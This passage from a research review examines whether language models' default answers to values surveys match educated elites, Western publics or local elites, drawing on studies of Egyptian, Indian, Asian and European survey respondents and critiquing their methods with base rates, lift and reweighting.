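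Berger's claim could still be true of a narrower group. He never meant his subculture to include everyone with a degree, and if it made up 1 per cent of Egyptians, the sample would contain about twelve of its members. Some of them might also have hidden secular views by giving God 10 out of 10, since the interviews took place face to face and in 40 per cent of them other people were near enough to follow the conversation.

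Secularism can also mean keeping religion out of government, and Egyptians are much more divided on that. Arab Barometer found in 2025 that a slight majority leaned against the idea that the country is better off with religious people in public office, and that most saw religion as a private matter. Its *Country Report* (2019), based on a survey of 2,400 Egyptians in autumn 2018, suggests that education does not explain this division. The report describes mixed feelings about political Islam "regardless of wealth and education". Egyptians preferred religious politicians, yet support for religious leaders' involvement in politics was generally falling.

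Piety is also a poor predictor of other values. A study of Egypt, Iran and Turkey, described in the International Political Science Association's *World Values Research*, attributes support for gender equality more to socioeconomic factors than to personal religiosity. A Cairo graduate could therefore hold fairly liberal views on women's work and still be as devout as a villager.

These findings make the importance of God a very good question for testing the local-elite default, although it can't show a sizeable education gradient within Egypt. A model that answers 6 when asked in Arabic matches no sizeable group of Egyptians, educated or not, and 10 is not a typical Western answer. The divorce question could show a large education gradient but may not distinguish a Cairo graduate from an American one.

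### Variation within nations and between them

Egypt is unusually uniform on religion, so it may not be typical. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), by Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, draws on much broader data. It combines twelve international survey programmes with national election studies from 17 countries, and uses questions that appear in more than one of them to place 2.13 million people, all surveyed in 2013 or later, on five common scales. The scales measure social liberalism (views on homosexuality, abortion, immigrants and minorities), economic left–right position, commitment to democracy, anti-elite sentiment, and views on the role of religion in law and government.

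On every scale, most of the variation lies within countries. That supports Fischer and Schwartz in their dispute with Akaliyski and others. The table also gives a rough size for the gap between two countries' averages, in standard deviations of all respondents. If a share $w$ of the variance lies within countries, and countries' averages follow a bell curve, two countries picked at random differ on average by

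$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sqrt{1-w}$$

| Scale | Variation within countries | Average gap between two random countries |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left–right | 91% | 0.34 |
| Anti-elite sentiment | 78% | 0.53 |
| Commitment to democracy | 70% | 0.62 |
| Social liberalism | 62% | 0.70 |
| Religion in government | 58% | 0.73 |

Education explains little of why people within a country disagree, though they disagree a lot. Ibrahim and colleagues compared people with tertiary education to people with only primary schooling. On commitment to democracy, the median gap across countries was 0.21, about a third of the gap between two random countries. The median education gap did not exceed 0.27 on any scale. Urban and rural residents differed even less, by a median of 0.06 to 0.11.

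The differences between groups were typically less than a quarter of the spread within a country. If two equal halves of a population differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, that difference accounts for only 1.6 per cent of the variance. Most of the disagreement among Egyptians or Indians must therefore be between people with similar schooling.

This also removes much of the conflict between Fischer and Schwartz and their critics. Wightman and colleagues note that Akaliyski and others rank the influence of nations above that of religions that cross borders and of demographic differences. That can be true even if most variation is within countries. For example, nationality might explain 38 per cent of the variation in social liberalism and education 2 per cent, with the remaining 60 per cent due to personality, family and everything else that surveys fail to capture.

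Greenfield proposed in 2014 that values vary widely within countries because people adapt them to local social conditions. Small gaps between graduates and non-graduates are some evidence against this, but comparing people by only one trait is a crude test. A combination of traits can explain much more of the variation, as it did for alignment scores in Europe.

These results suggest a modest gap between groups in Egypt on divorce. Individual answers there have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so a gap of a quarter of that would be about 0.7 points. By comparison, the averages for Egypt and Nigeria are 2.5 points apart. The 0.7-point figure is only a rough estimate, because a single question can divide people more sharply than a scale built from many, and medians across countries are a poor guide to any one country. Noise in the scales may also make the gaps between groups look smaller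 than they are.

The comparison between countries again depends on measurement invariance. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who warned in 2016 that the WVS value scales lack it outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks and found their main results broadly robust. Two scales, commitment to democracy and economic left–right, did worst in these checks, chiefly in comparisons between Africa and other regions. They also had the least data for Africa, where they could measure most countries on only two or three scales.

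### Education does not have the same effect everywhere

Small gaps could still matter if they all pointed the same way, because a model might then lean consistently towards graduates. On two scales, nearly all of them do, with more educated people being more socially liberal and more committed to democracy in at least nine countries out of ten. Egyptians' views of democracy fit this pattern. In Arab Barometer's 2025 survey, the least educated Egyptians were the most likely to think that the type of government makes no difference to people like them. When asked what democracy mainly consists of, the least educated put more emphasis on basic necessities, while the more educated put somewhat more on civil liberties and equality under the law.

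In most of the world, graduates differ from their compatriots in roughly the same direction as Western publics differ from other publics. A model that leans this way could therefore be following either graduates or Western publics.

The effect of education on anti-elite sentiment, which combines distrust of institutions with a belief that corruption is widespread, varies by region. The highly educated were more anti-elite than people with only primary schooling in 36 of 39 sub-Saharan African countries and in 14 of 17 countries in East Asia and the Pacific. They were less anti-elite in 33 of 44 countries in Europe and Central Asia, and in the United States and Canada. One plausible reason is that education makes people better informed about their institutions, which would lower trust where institutions work badly and raise it where they work well.

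Reversals like this occurred in about one country in four across all the combinations of group and scale that Ibrahim and colleagues examined. Even age, among the most reliable dividing lines, makes little difference in Nigeria, where people over 65 were very slightly more liberal on social questions than people under 30.

According to Wightman and colleagues, Miles and Yeh found in 2022 that the effects of demographic traits on personal values vary significantly between countries, whereas Vilar, Liu and Gouveia found in 2020 that culture makes little or no difference to the effects of age and gender. Both findings can be true if the effects of education vary more between countries than those of age and gender. That would make sense, since what people learn at school and university differs between countries.

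Questions about trust and corruption could therefore distinguish educated Nigerians from educated Americans, which questions about democracy could not. If Nigeria follows the regional pattern, a model that defaults to the local elite's views should express more distrust of Nigerian institutions than the average Nigerian does. The question would have to name Nigeria, because a model that hasn't been assigned a country has no national institutions of its own to judge. Even then, an answer that matched Nigerian graduates' views might only mean that the model's training data included the newspaper coverage of corruption that they read.

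## Models' own answers matched to respondents in twelve Asian societies

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes the Model doth preach*, identified the individual respondents in twelve Asian societies whose answers were most like the models' own, then looked at who those people were. The models resembled university graduates in Vietnam, but in Cambodia they resembled people who had not finished primary school. Much of that contrast comes from the make-up of the samples.

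### Finding the respondents closest to a model

The human answers come from surveys of religion and national identity. The largest, Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021), covers 29,999 people interviewed between November 2019 and March 2020. Later Pew surveys cover 23,512 people in Japan, Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Thailand. Shankar and colleagues put the questions to five small open models from Meta, Mistral and Google, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. The models have 3 to 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than the systems most people use now.

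The researchers gave the models no persona and asked everything in English, because they had no reliable way to check translations. For each question, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. They repeated this with paraphrased wordings and five random seeds and kept the most common answer, so that each model had one answer per question, as a human respondent would.

They then compared each model with every respondent using the Hamming distance, the share of questions the two answered differently. A villager who disagrees with the model on 40 of 100 questions is at distance 0.4. This measure equals one minus exact-match accuracy, so a near miss counts as a full disagreement. The researchers left out any question that Pew had not asked everybody.

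Finally, they took the closest 1,000 respondents in India, about 3 per cent of the sample, and the closest 100 in each of the other societies. Each model's profile combined the most common religion, sex, age group, level of education and other traits among those people. In India, most of the models had the profile of a married Hindu man aged 35 to 44, with a high-school education, from the rural north and from the General Category, the group of castes at the top of the Indian hierarchy.

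Shankar and colleagues argue that it is better to work from individual respondents, with all their traits together, than to score each group separately, as Santurkar and colleagues did, because traits such as age and education are related. But Shankar and colleagues' last step takes the most common value of each trait separately, which loses this advantage. The resulting profile may describe very few of the people it summarises. The Indian profile is Hindu, male, General Category, secondary-educated, rural and northern, and if these traits were unrelated, only about six in every 1,000 people in the sample would have all of them.

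### Base rates and lift

A group can be the largest among the closest respondents merely because it is the largest in the sample. To find out whether a model favours the group, we need its lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{group's share of the closest respondents}}{\text{group's share of the whole sample}}$$

A lift of 1 means that the group is as common among the closest respondents as in the sample. Suppose that 70 per cent of a sample is rural and 60 per cent of the closest respondents are. The profile will be "rural", even though the lift is 0.86 for rural people (60/70) and 1.33 for urban people (40/30), which means that the model is closer to urban people.

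A profile names only the most common groups, so it doesn't show their lift. Comparing it with the raw sample can still show which traits need an explanation. The raw sample is the right one to use because the method counts every respondent once. Pew designed its sample to over-represent Muslims, Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists, Jains and people in the Northeast, although it ended up with fewer Muslims and Jains than a proportional sample would have had. It then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling (Sahgal, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Appendix A*). For example, the 1,782 Sikhs it interviewed count as 703 people in the published results.

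| Trait in the Indian profile | Share of the raw sample | Largest group in the raw sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 77% | Hindu |
| Rural | 69% | Rural |
| General Category | 34% | General Category |
| Northern | 24% | Northern |
| Male | 49% | Female, 51% |
| High-school education | At most 27% | No formal schooling, 45% |

The first three traits are not evidence about the models, since 1,000 respondents picked at random would very probably have produced them too. The profile would still be rural even if urban people made up 49 per cent of the closest respondents, a lift of 1.6. The northern result is hardly better evidence, because the North would be the largest region in about six out of ten random samples of 1,000, even though it supplied only slightly more interviews than the East (7,238 against 6,852).

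The caste result is the easiest to misread. General Category respondents are the largest caste group in the raw sample, numbering 10,346 according to VoxDash, a website that tabulates survey data. In Pew Research Center's weighted results, they make up only 30 per cent, behind Other or Most Backward Classes, a broad category of disadvantaged castes, at 35 per cent. Anyone who compared the profile with the published percentages would wrongly take it as evidence that the models favour upper castes.

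The published percentages differ by source. According to Pew Research Center's *Measuring caste in India*, 25 per cent of Indians identify as members of Scheduled Castes, also known as Dalits, but the figure in the 2011 census was 17 per cent. The census counted only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists as Scheduled Castes and checked people's answers against official lists. If 20 per cent of a model's closest respondents were Dalits, their lift would be 0.8 using Pew's figure and 1.2 using the census figure.

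Models may well favour upper castes in other ways. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, and compared the characters' castes and religions with official population figures. Dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population, even when the prompt included the earlier stories and asked for a different one. This comparison does use base rates, but it covers the characters a model writes about, and their opinions need not match the model's own answers.

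### What the Indian profile says about education

Sex and education are the only two traits in the table that the makeup of the raw sample doesn't explain. The surplus of men could be trivial, because the profile would be male even if only 51 per cent of the closest respondents were men. The education result is harder to dismiss. If the other groups kept their proportions, people with secondary education would have to make up more than 38 per cent of the closest 1,000, at least 1.4 times their share of the sample, to outnumber people with no schooling. One model, the tuned Llama 3.1, had a primary-school profile instead. This also suggests a tilt towards people with schooling, because those with primary education were only 17 per cent of the sample yet outnumbered the unschooled among the model's closest respondents.

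College graduates don't appear in the profile, but this is not evidence against an educated default, because the method reports only the most common group and only 9 per cent of the sample had any post-secondary education. Even if their share of the closest respondents were three times their share of the sample, it would be only 27 per cent, probably too small for them to appear in the profile.

Pew's results also show how large the education gaps in India are, and that regional ones are often larger:

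| Share of Indians who | Less than college | College graduates | Lowest region | Highest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in fate | 71% | 64% | 40% (Northeast) | 78% (East) |
| Believe in astrology | 44% | 42% | 32% (West) | 51% (South) |
| Trust religious ritual to treat illness | 47% | 39% | 31% (West) | 64% (Northeast) |

Education matters more for belief in magic than for belief in God. Among people with no schooling, 46 per cent think magic, witchcraft or sorcery can influence people's lives, compared with 29 per cent of graduates. Belief in God is almost the same among people without a degree (97 per cent) and graduates (96 per cent). Higher-status people are not always more secular. General Category Indians are less likely than those in lower castes to believe in magic (33 against 42 per cent) but slightly more likely to be certain that God exists (82 against 78 per cent).

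With gaps like these, a search for the closest respondents could easily sort Indians by region first and education second. The tuned Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models had western profiles, while the others had northern ones. A small shift would be enough to cause that difference, since 22 per cent of the sample lived in the West and 24 per cent in the North. The Central region contains Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, but it supplied only 7 per cent of the interviews, so it had little chance of appearing.

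### Graduates in Vietnam and primary-school leavers in Cambodia

In the other societies, the models' profiles range from incomplete primary schooling to a university degree. VoxDash also gives the education of the people in Pew's samples, which accounts for much of the range:

| Society | Education in the usual profile | That group's share of the sample | Largest group in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
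| Cambodia | Incomplete primary | 43% | Incomplete primary |
| Sri Lanka | Senior secondary | 40% | Senior secondary |
| Taiwan | Bachelor's degree | 36% | Bachelor's degree |
| Hong Kong | Upper secondary or more | 33% (upper secondary) | Upper secondary |
| Japan | University | 29% (bachelor's), 37% with postgraduates | Upper secondary, 37% |
| Thailand | Upper secondary | 17% | Primary, 37% |
| Vietnam | Bachelor's degree | 8% | Upper secondary, 39% |

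The Cambodian and Sri Lankan profiles, which are also rural, are not strong evidence against an elite default, because each profile's education level is that of the largest educational group in the sample, and most people in both countries live in the countryside. Cambodians with a bachelor's degree were under 3 per cent of the sample, so they could have had a lift of 10 and still been outnumbered. Similarly, Taiwan's graduate profile is not evidence for an elite default, because VoxDash's figures show that graduates were the largest group in the sample there.

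Vietnam is different. For graduates to be the largest education group among the closest 100 respondents, about 30 of the 100 would have to be graduates, assuming the non-graduates kept their proportions in the sample. A random hundred would include eight. The implied lift of about 3.8 is far too large to be chance, and it is the study's best evidence that, outside the West, models are closer to educated people. The pattern is milder in Thailand, where people with upper secondary education, general or vocational, would need a lift of about 1.8 to outnumber those who stopped at primary school. Two of the ten models, again the tuned Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, matched those who stopped at primary school instead.

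In Japan, the result depends on what counts as university-educated. Graduates need a lift of about 1.2 if the profile covers only bachelor's degrees, but hardly any if it includes postgraduates, because the combined group was already about as numerous in VoxDash's figures as people who stopped at upper secondary school. Singapore also has a graduate profile, and in Malaysia most models matched people with upper secondary education or more. Both countries are wealthier and better educated than Cambodia, so the samples may explain their profiles as much as they explain Taiwan's.

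Other traits fit an urban, secular elite less well. The Vietnamese profile belongs to the north-central and central coastal provinces, which include neither Hanoi nor Ho Chi Minh City. In South Korea, the models' closest respondents were mostly Buddhists aged over 60, although most of the public reported no religion. If models matched less religious people everywhere, unaffiliated Koreans should have been the closest match. The closest respondents did tend to live in or around Seoul, but so does nearly half the country.

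The Vietnamese result doesn't show whether models default to Western views or to educated ones either. The search covers one country at a time, so it compares Vietnamese graduates only with other Vietnamese people, never with Americans who left school at sixteen. The questions were also in English, so whether models default to the views of local elites remains largely untested.

### Ten models with nearly the same profile

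Shankar and colleagues present as their main finding that the models are similar, and warn that models could spread a single worldview. But profiles that mostly repeat the largest groups in a sample will be similar for any ten models, however much the models' opinions differ. The researchers give some of the right caveats, writing that the profiles inherit the samples' biases, do not apply beyond these surveys and serve only to show how alike the models are. They add that the method treats every question as equally relevant, and that other languages might produce other profiles.

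They do not always apply these caveats. They attribute the female profile in Vietnam to the larger number of women in the sample, which is the right kind of explanation. But they suggest that models match people from Java because so much Indonesian text online comes from there, even though more than half of Indonesians live on Java, which could also explain the match.

Another possible reason for the similarity is that small models tend to choose options by their position or label, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Paraphrasing a question doesn't change the order of its options. If all ten models often picked the first option, they would share the same nearest respondents regardless of the options' content. A simple check would be to run the method on two imaginary respondents, one who answers at random and one who always picks the first option. If a model's profile also emerges for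 them, it isn't evidence of the model's values.

The base and tuned versions of each model also had much the same profiles, whereas in the American data the tuned OpenAI models had leaned towards liberal and well-off people. Shankar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning has less effect because it trains models to copy written answers, without human feedback. That can't be the whole explanation, since Meta and Google also used human feedback to tune these versions of Llama and Gemma. A profile is also too coarse to show most changes. Tuning could double the share of graduates among a model's closest Indian respondents, from 9 to 18 per cent, without altering the profile.

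In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to steer the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models towards the views of particular religious groups in India. They stated the religion in an already answered multiple-choice question, in a description of the person, or in an instruction to answer as a member of the group. The models' average distance from each religious group barely changed. When a model answered as a Muslim, its written explanations included Arabic greetings and honorifics, but its opinions changed little.

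This is a failure of simulation, so it is not evidence about whose views the models hold by default. The test was also rather insensitive. If a tenth of the questions divide Hindus from Muslims, and steering changes a model's answers to half of those, its average distance from any group can move by at most 0.05. Scoring only the questions on which religious groups disagree would show whether the steering had really failed.

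### The 2026 audit

*Mind the Gap*, by most of the same team, studies the same twelve societies. It drops the profiles and compares each model's probabilities with the public's whole distribution of answers. It uses Pew's weights, which removes the problem of the raw sample. It also adds two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind today's best models.

The headline result is that the two models represent public opinion less well on religion. On the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues devised, GPT-4o-mini fell from 95.2 per cent on non-religious questions to 90.2 per cent on religious ones, and Gemini from 94.6 to 89.9 per cent. A finer breakdown in the same paper makes the gap look less special:

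| Questions about | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious matters | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographics | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

The headline scores for non-religious questions are identical to those for government and politics alone, the best category for both models. GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions than on religious ones, and Gemini did slightly worse on the remaining non-religious questions than on religious ones. On the paper's other two measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the similar Hellinger distance, the religious questions made a difference of less than 0.02, and for Gemini they improved the match. The researchers identified religious questions by the words "religion" or "religious", which would miss a question about God or prayer that used neither. The results support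 the conclusion that these models represent Asian opinion on politics better than on religion, but not that religion is uniquely hard for them.

For this study, paid translators put the questionnaires into local languages, and the team checked that they agreed with one another. Local languages brought three open models closer to the public on the Jensen–Shannon measure, where 0 means identical answers:

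| Model | Public and language | In English | In the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | Sri Lanka, Sinhala | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | South Korea, Korean | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Taiwan, Chinese | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The Hellinger distance hardly changed in any of the three cases. Even in Chinese, the Llama model's answers overlapped little with those of Taiwanese respondents, so a model that can reply in a language may still not match its speakers. According to the paper's discussion, local languages sometimes widened the gaps. Telling the two commercial models that they were citizens of the country also moved their answers on religion closer to the public's, which the religious prompts had not done with the small Llama models.

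Another test in the paper partly addresses whether the models favour high-status groups. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the more plausible of two scenarios about an Indian religious community, one favourable and one unfavourable. It tended to choose unfavourable scenarios for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and favourable ones for Hindus, Sikhs and Christians. This pattern does not follow social rank, since about three-quarters of Jains belong to the General Category, according to Pew Research Center. However, the test shows which scenarios the model rates as plausible for a community, not whether its own answers match the opinions of that community's members.

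The paper aimed in part to learn whether local languages reduce bias towards particular groups within a country, but its survey comparisons are all national, and none of the published results divides the public by class or education. A shift of 0.15 towards Sri Lankans in Sinhala could be towards Colombo graduates, rural people or both. Pew's files record each respondent's education, so the team could repeat the comparison separately for graduates and everyone else, in English and in Sinhala. A much larger gain among graduates would be the first direct sign of a local-elite default in these data.

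## Country and social class compared in the European Social Survey

The search through the Asian surveys examined each country separately, so it could not show whether nationality or social position matters more. That comparison requires scoring people from many countries against the same answers, which Wightman and colleagues did in August 2026 using default answers from recent commercial models. Their respondents are nearly all European, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent for Africa, Asia or Latin America, so theirs is the best available test of country against class. Both country and social position mattered, and differences in the countries' social make-up explained very little of the gap between countries.

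### Scoring ten models against 50,116 people

The human answers come from the eleventh wave of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose it partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and results in training. They kept 47 questions about values and opinions. Twenty-one come from a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each describes a person, such as one who thinks people should follow rules at all times, and asks how much the respondent is like that person. The other 26 cover topics such as trust, the European Union, climate change, gay rights and equality between the sexes.

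The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, with identical wording and no persona or mention of a country. The most common answer counted as the model's answer. Each respondent then received an alignment score for each model. Like the normalised distance used for the American data, this score gives partial credit for near misses, but it divides each difference by the number of options rather than by that number minus one. On a question with answers from 0 to 10, a difference of 0.09 in the score is about one point.

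Some questions had several versions, for 53 wordings in all. For eight of them, at least one model refused to answer on every attempt, so the main results use the other 45. The eight include questions about the respondent's own position between left and right and about whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Human respondents also skipped these two questions most often.

The models' average scores, which ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, are less impressive than they look. If people used every option equally often, a model that always chose the middle would score about 0.75, and random guessing would score about 0.67. Real answers are less evenly spread, so the comparison is rough, but six of the ten models scored between 0.58 and 0.61, below both figures. One reason for these low scores may be that a language model answers "not like me at all" to a description of someone who wants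 to be rich or likes adventures simply because it is a computer program.

The differences between groups are more reliable than the scores. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' 20 answers to each question, the average scores changed noticeably, but each group's position relative to the average stayed much the same. The group results below are averages over the ten models.

### Which Europeans the models match best

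| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Sweden (best-matched country) and Bulgaria (worst) | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and the worst-matched denominations (Muslims and Eastern Orthodox) | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 |
| Muslims and the whole sample | 0.035 lower |
| People on farms or in the countryside and the whole sample | 0.0145 higher |
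| People who do not feel part of the ethnic majority and the whole sample | 0.010 lower |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

Scores rise with nearly every measure of social position. They increase with income and with education, with a noticeable jump between people with a master's degree and those with a doctorate. They are also higher for people in white-collar occupations and those who grew up without money troubles, and lower for unemployed people.

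Residence is the exception. People on farms or in the countryside scored highest, and people in the suburbs of big cities scored higher than those in the cities. These results do not support the urban part of the claim that models default to educated urban elites. However, the figures pool all thirty countries, so rural people may score well partly because more of them live in countries that the models match well.

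How well the models matched people also had no simple relationship to internet use. The models matched both the people who spend the most time online and those who spend the least. If models merely reflected the people who write most of the internet, people who are hardly ever online should have been among the worst matched.

More religious people scored lower than less religious ones. Wightman and colleagues suspect that the questions about gay rights and gender equality are responsible, because most models either refuse to answer them or favour equal rights. Because the comparison pools respondents from different countries, part of the gap between denominations is also a gap between countries. Eastern Orthodox respondents live mainly in countries such as Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece, while many of the Protestants are Scandinavian.

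The gradient could be an artefact of how people use answer scales. To test this, the researchers calculated how closely a hypothetical model that always chose the middle answer would match each group. It matched some groups better than others, but not in the pattern that the real models showed. This check can't detect agreement bias, which could make a model that keeps answering "not like me" seem closer to graduates. Agreement bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because the four models with much higher average scores had broadly similar group patterns.

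### Giving every country the same social make-up

The rival explanation is that models look Western only because Western countries have more educated, secular people. As an invented example, suppose that in every country graduates score 0.70 and everyone else scores 0.60. A country where half the people are graduates then averages 0.65, and one where a fifth are graduates averages 0.62, even though nationality has no effect. Giving graduates the same weight in both countries' averages would remove the difference.

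Wightman and colleagues ran this test on fifteen traits at once. They trained a program to estimate, from someone's education, income, religion and other traits, how likely that person was to live in each country. Then they gave extra weight to people whose traits were unusual for their own country but common in the whole sample. For example, a Bulgarian with a profile common elsewhere in Europe counted for more than one with a typically Bulgarian profile. Reweighting made the thirty samples much more similar in social make-up, and the researchers then compared the countries' average scores again.

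The spread between countries, measured by the standard deviation of their averages, barely changed:

| Model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0315 | 0.0294 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0241 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.0231 | 0.0228 | 1% |
| Mistral Large | 0.0168 | 0.0143 | 15% |

Mistral Large had the largest reduction and DeepSeek V4 the smallest. For six of the ten models, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Differences in schooling and money are therefore not the main reason the models match Sweden better than Bulgaria. Something else about the countries matters, such as their politics, their history or the debates in their newspapers.

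The main weakness is that religious denomination remained noticeably unbalanced after the reweighting. Reweighting can make a rare kind of person count for more, but it can't add people who are missing from a sample, and there are few Protestants in Bulgaria. Denomination is also the trait with the widest gap in scores, so some of the remaining difference between countries could be religious. Some countries' results also depended on the method used to handle people with very rare profiles. Israel moved from about 0.02 below the average to roughly the average under one method and stayed near its original position under two others. The overall spread and the broad order of the countries persisted under all three.

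### How much country and social traits explain

Reweighting deals with country averages. To explain individual scores, Wightman and colleagues predicted each person's score from country alone, from the fifteen social traits alone, and from both together. They tested these predictions on people they had left out when fitting the models.

Country alone explained between 15 and 22 per cent of the variation for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were Mistral Large, at 7 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 28 per cent. The fifteen social traits together explained roughly as much as country, or less. Country and the traits combined explained much more, from 28 per cent for DeepSeek V4 to 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Since country alone explained 15 to 22 per cent for both of these models, the traits added at least 20 percentage points for Opus 4.7 and between 6 and 13 for DeepSeek V4. This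 suggests that country and class are largely separate influences.

Claude Opus 4.6 tended to choose options near the middle, so its scores were clearly lower for people who gave extreme answers. If people in some countries express themselves more strongly than people in others, part of the model's country effect reflects how strongly people answer rather than what they value. But Mistral Large had the same tendency and the smallest country effect, so favoring middle options does not reliably inflate the role of country.

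Allowing the traits to interact hardly improved the predictions. Being both poor and religious, for example, lowers a person's score by about the sum of the two effects. Allowing the traits to interact with country improved the predictions only moderately, which suggests that education, income and religion have broadly similar effects across Europe.

On the 21 Schwartz items alone, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than it did on the full set, both in absolute terms and relative to social traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country remained far ahead of social traits. A likely reason for the drop is that the Schwartz items are abstract. A Swede and a Bulgarian may both think it important to treat everyone equally yet disagree about whether gay couples should adopt children, and national politics has more influence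 on views on adoption. These results therefore give some support to both sides in the dispute over national culture.

The full set is the better guide for comparing a Cairo graduate with a villager, because the World Values Survey questions about divorce or men's right to a job are also about concrete issues.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used the same wave of the survey to test how well two small open models could simulate individual respondents, and also found that country mattered a great deal. When the prompt gave only gender, age and year of birth, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52, and further details about the person brought no consistent gain. The models were almost useless at predicting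 individuals' answers, and averaging the real results of neighbouring countries gave better estimates of a country's views than the models did. Because the study tests simulation, it shows only what the models associate with a country's name.

Wang also found that when prompts gave only a range of numbers for the answer, the models ranked countries backwards on some questions, apparently because they confused the two ends of the scale. Describing both ends in words fixed this. Wightman and colleagues did this in every prompt, so their results should be less affected.

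### Consequences for the three hypotheses

In Europe, country seems to matter more than education, contrary to the educated default. Fifteen traits, including education, together explain no more than country does. A rough version of the four-group comparison also supports this. Religious denomination had the widest gap of any trait, at 0.051, so the education gap must be smaller, while Sweden and Bulgaria are 0.0896 apart. If the two effects add up, the models match a Swede with little schooling better than a Bulgarian with a doctorate.

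But Sweden and Bulgaria are the extremes. If the country averages follow a bell curve, two of the thirty countries picked at random differ by about 0.03, less than the 0.0385 gap between people who feel comfortable on their income and people who are struggling. For many pairs of countries, a comfortable person in the worse-matched country would still match better than a struggling person in the better-matched one. A weaker version of the educated default, in which social position matters alongside country, fits the data well.

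The Western default explanation fits the data better, but "Western" is a matter of degree even inside Europe. The best-matched countries are in Scandinavia and central Europe, and the worst-matched are in the Balkans and the Baltic region. The education gradient is also consistent with this explanation, because educated Bulgarians may hold views closer to Swedish ones than other Bulgarians do. Wightman and colleagues could have used the survey data to adjust for each respondent's distance from Swedish opinion, but they did not.

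The study does not test whether models default to the views of a country's elite, because all the prompts were in English and none named a country. An easy first step would be to ask the same questions in Bulgarian and see whether educated Bulgarians' scores rise most.

### Limits on applying the results to Egypt, India and Nigeria

The finding that country matters after adjusting for social make-up probably applies beyond the countries surveyed, but the sizes of the effects may not. Egypt is further from Sweden than Bulgaria is on religion and on equality between the sexes, so it would be surprising if adding Egypt to the comparison made nationality matter less.

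Religion is the clearest example of the difficulty. It produced the widest gaps of any social trait in Europe, but it barely divides Egyptians, almost all of whom rate the importance of God at 10 out of 10. The deficit for European Muslims doesn't tell us much about Egyptians either, since Muslims are a minority in most of the countries surveyed and many come from migrant families. Reweighting would also fail, because giving Egypt a European social make-up would mean placing enormous weight on the few Egyptians in the sample who are not religious.

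On some questions, education could have the opposite effect in Nigeria from its effect in Europe, as it does for anti-elite sentiment in most of sub-Saharan Africa. If this were true of trust in institutions such as the United Nations, which the European questionnaire covers, a model that expressed moderate trust might match both European graduates and Nigerians with little schooling.

The fifteen traits leave out some of India's divisions, above all caste. The high scores of rural Europeans are also no reason to expect that models match villagers in Bihar or Upper Egypt, because someone living in the Swedish countryside, for example, may be a well-paid commuter.

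### No equivalent study outside Europe

Wightman and colleagues call for similar work with Afrobarometer, which surveys more than 35 African countries, and Latinobarómetro, its Latin American counterpart. As of December 2026, no such study seems to exist. There also seems to be no study that uses the WVS, Arab Barometer or the surveys of Lokniti, an Indian research programme, to compare models' default answers with those of individuals from different education levels or classes in several non-Western countries.

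Several studies come close to comparing country with social class. Haslett and colleagues compared models' default answers with those of 2,808 individual Chinese people and 2,357 Americans from the WVS, but did not divide either group by education. They found that the questions contributing most to the models' American lean were about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese graduates and non-graduates might well disagree about the first two, so splitting the same data by education could show whether the models are at least closer to the graduates than to other Chinese people. Taday Morocho and colleagues split default scores by education, but only for Americans.

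Two other studies used WVS data from non-Western countries but told the models which country to answer for. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer 101 questions for countries such as Egypt, India and Kenya. It compared their answers with those of whole national populations.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied individual respondents in ten countries, including Peru, Malaysia and Armenia. They used a method from anthropology that estimates a group's consensus answers and then scores each member by closeness to that consensus. On religious values, the models' consensus matched the human one on every question in the five more ethnically diverse countries and on 80 per cent of questions in the other five. But the models agreed with one another more than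 the people did. A group of models like this can reproduce a country's mainstream view while leaving out those who dissent from it. Pothugunta and Lalor leave the study of groups within countries to future work.

The data for an African version of the European study are ready to use. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate people, includes 213 Afrobarometer questions with an average of 52,900 responses each. It also records each respondent's education level and whether they live in a town or a rural area. Researchers could put the same questions to models without a persona and score the answers against each respondent's, as the European study did.

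## Simulated respondents in Egypt, Chile and other countries

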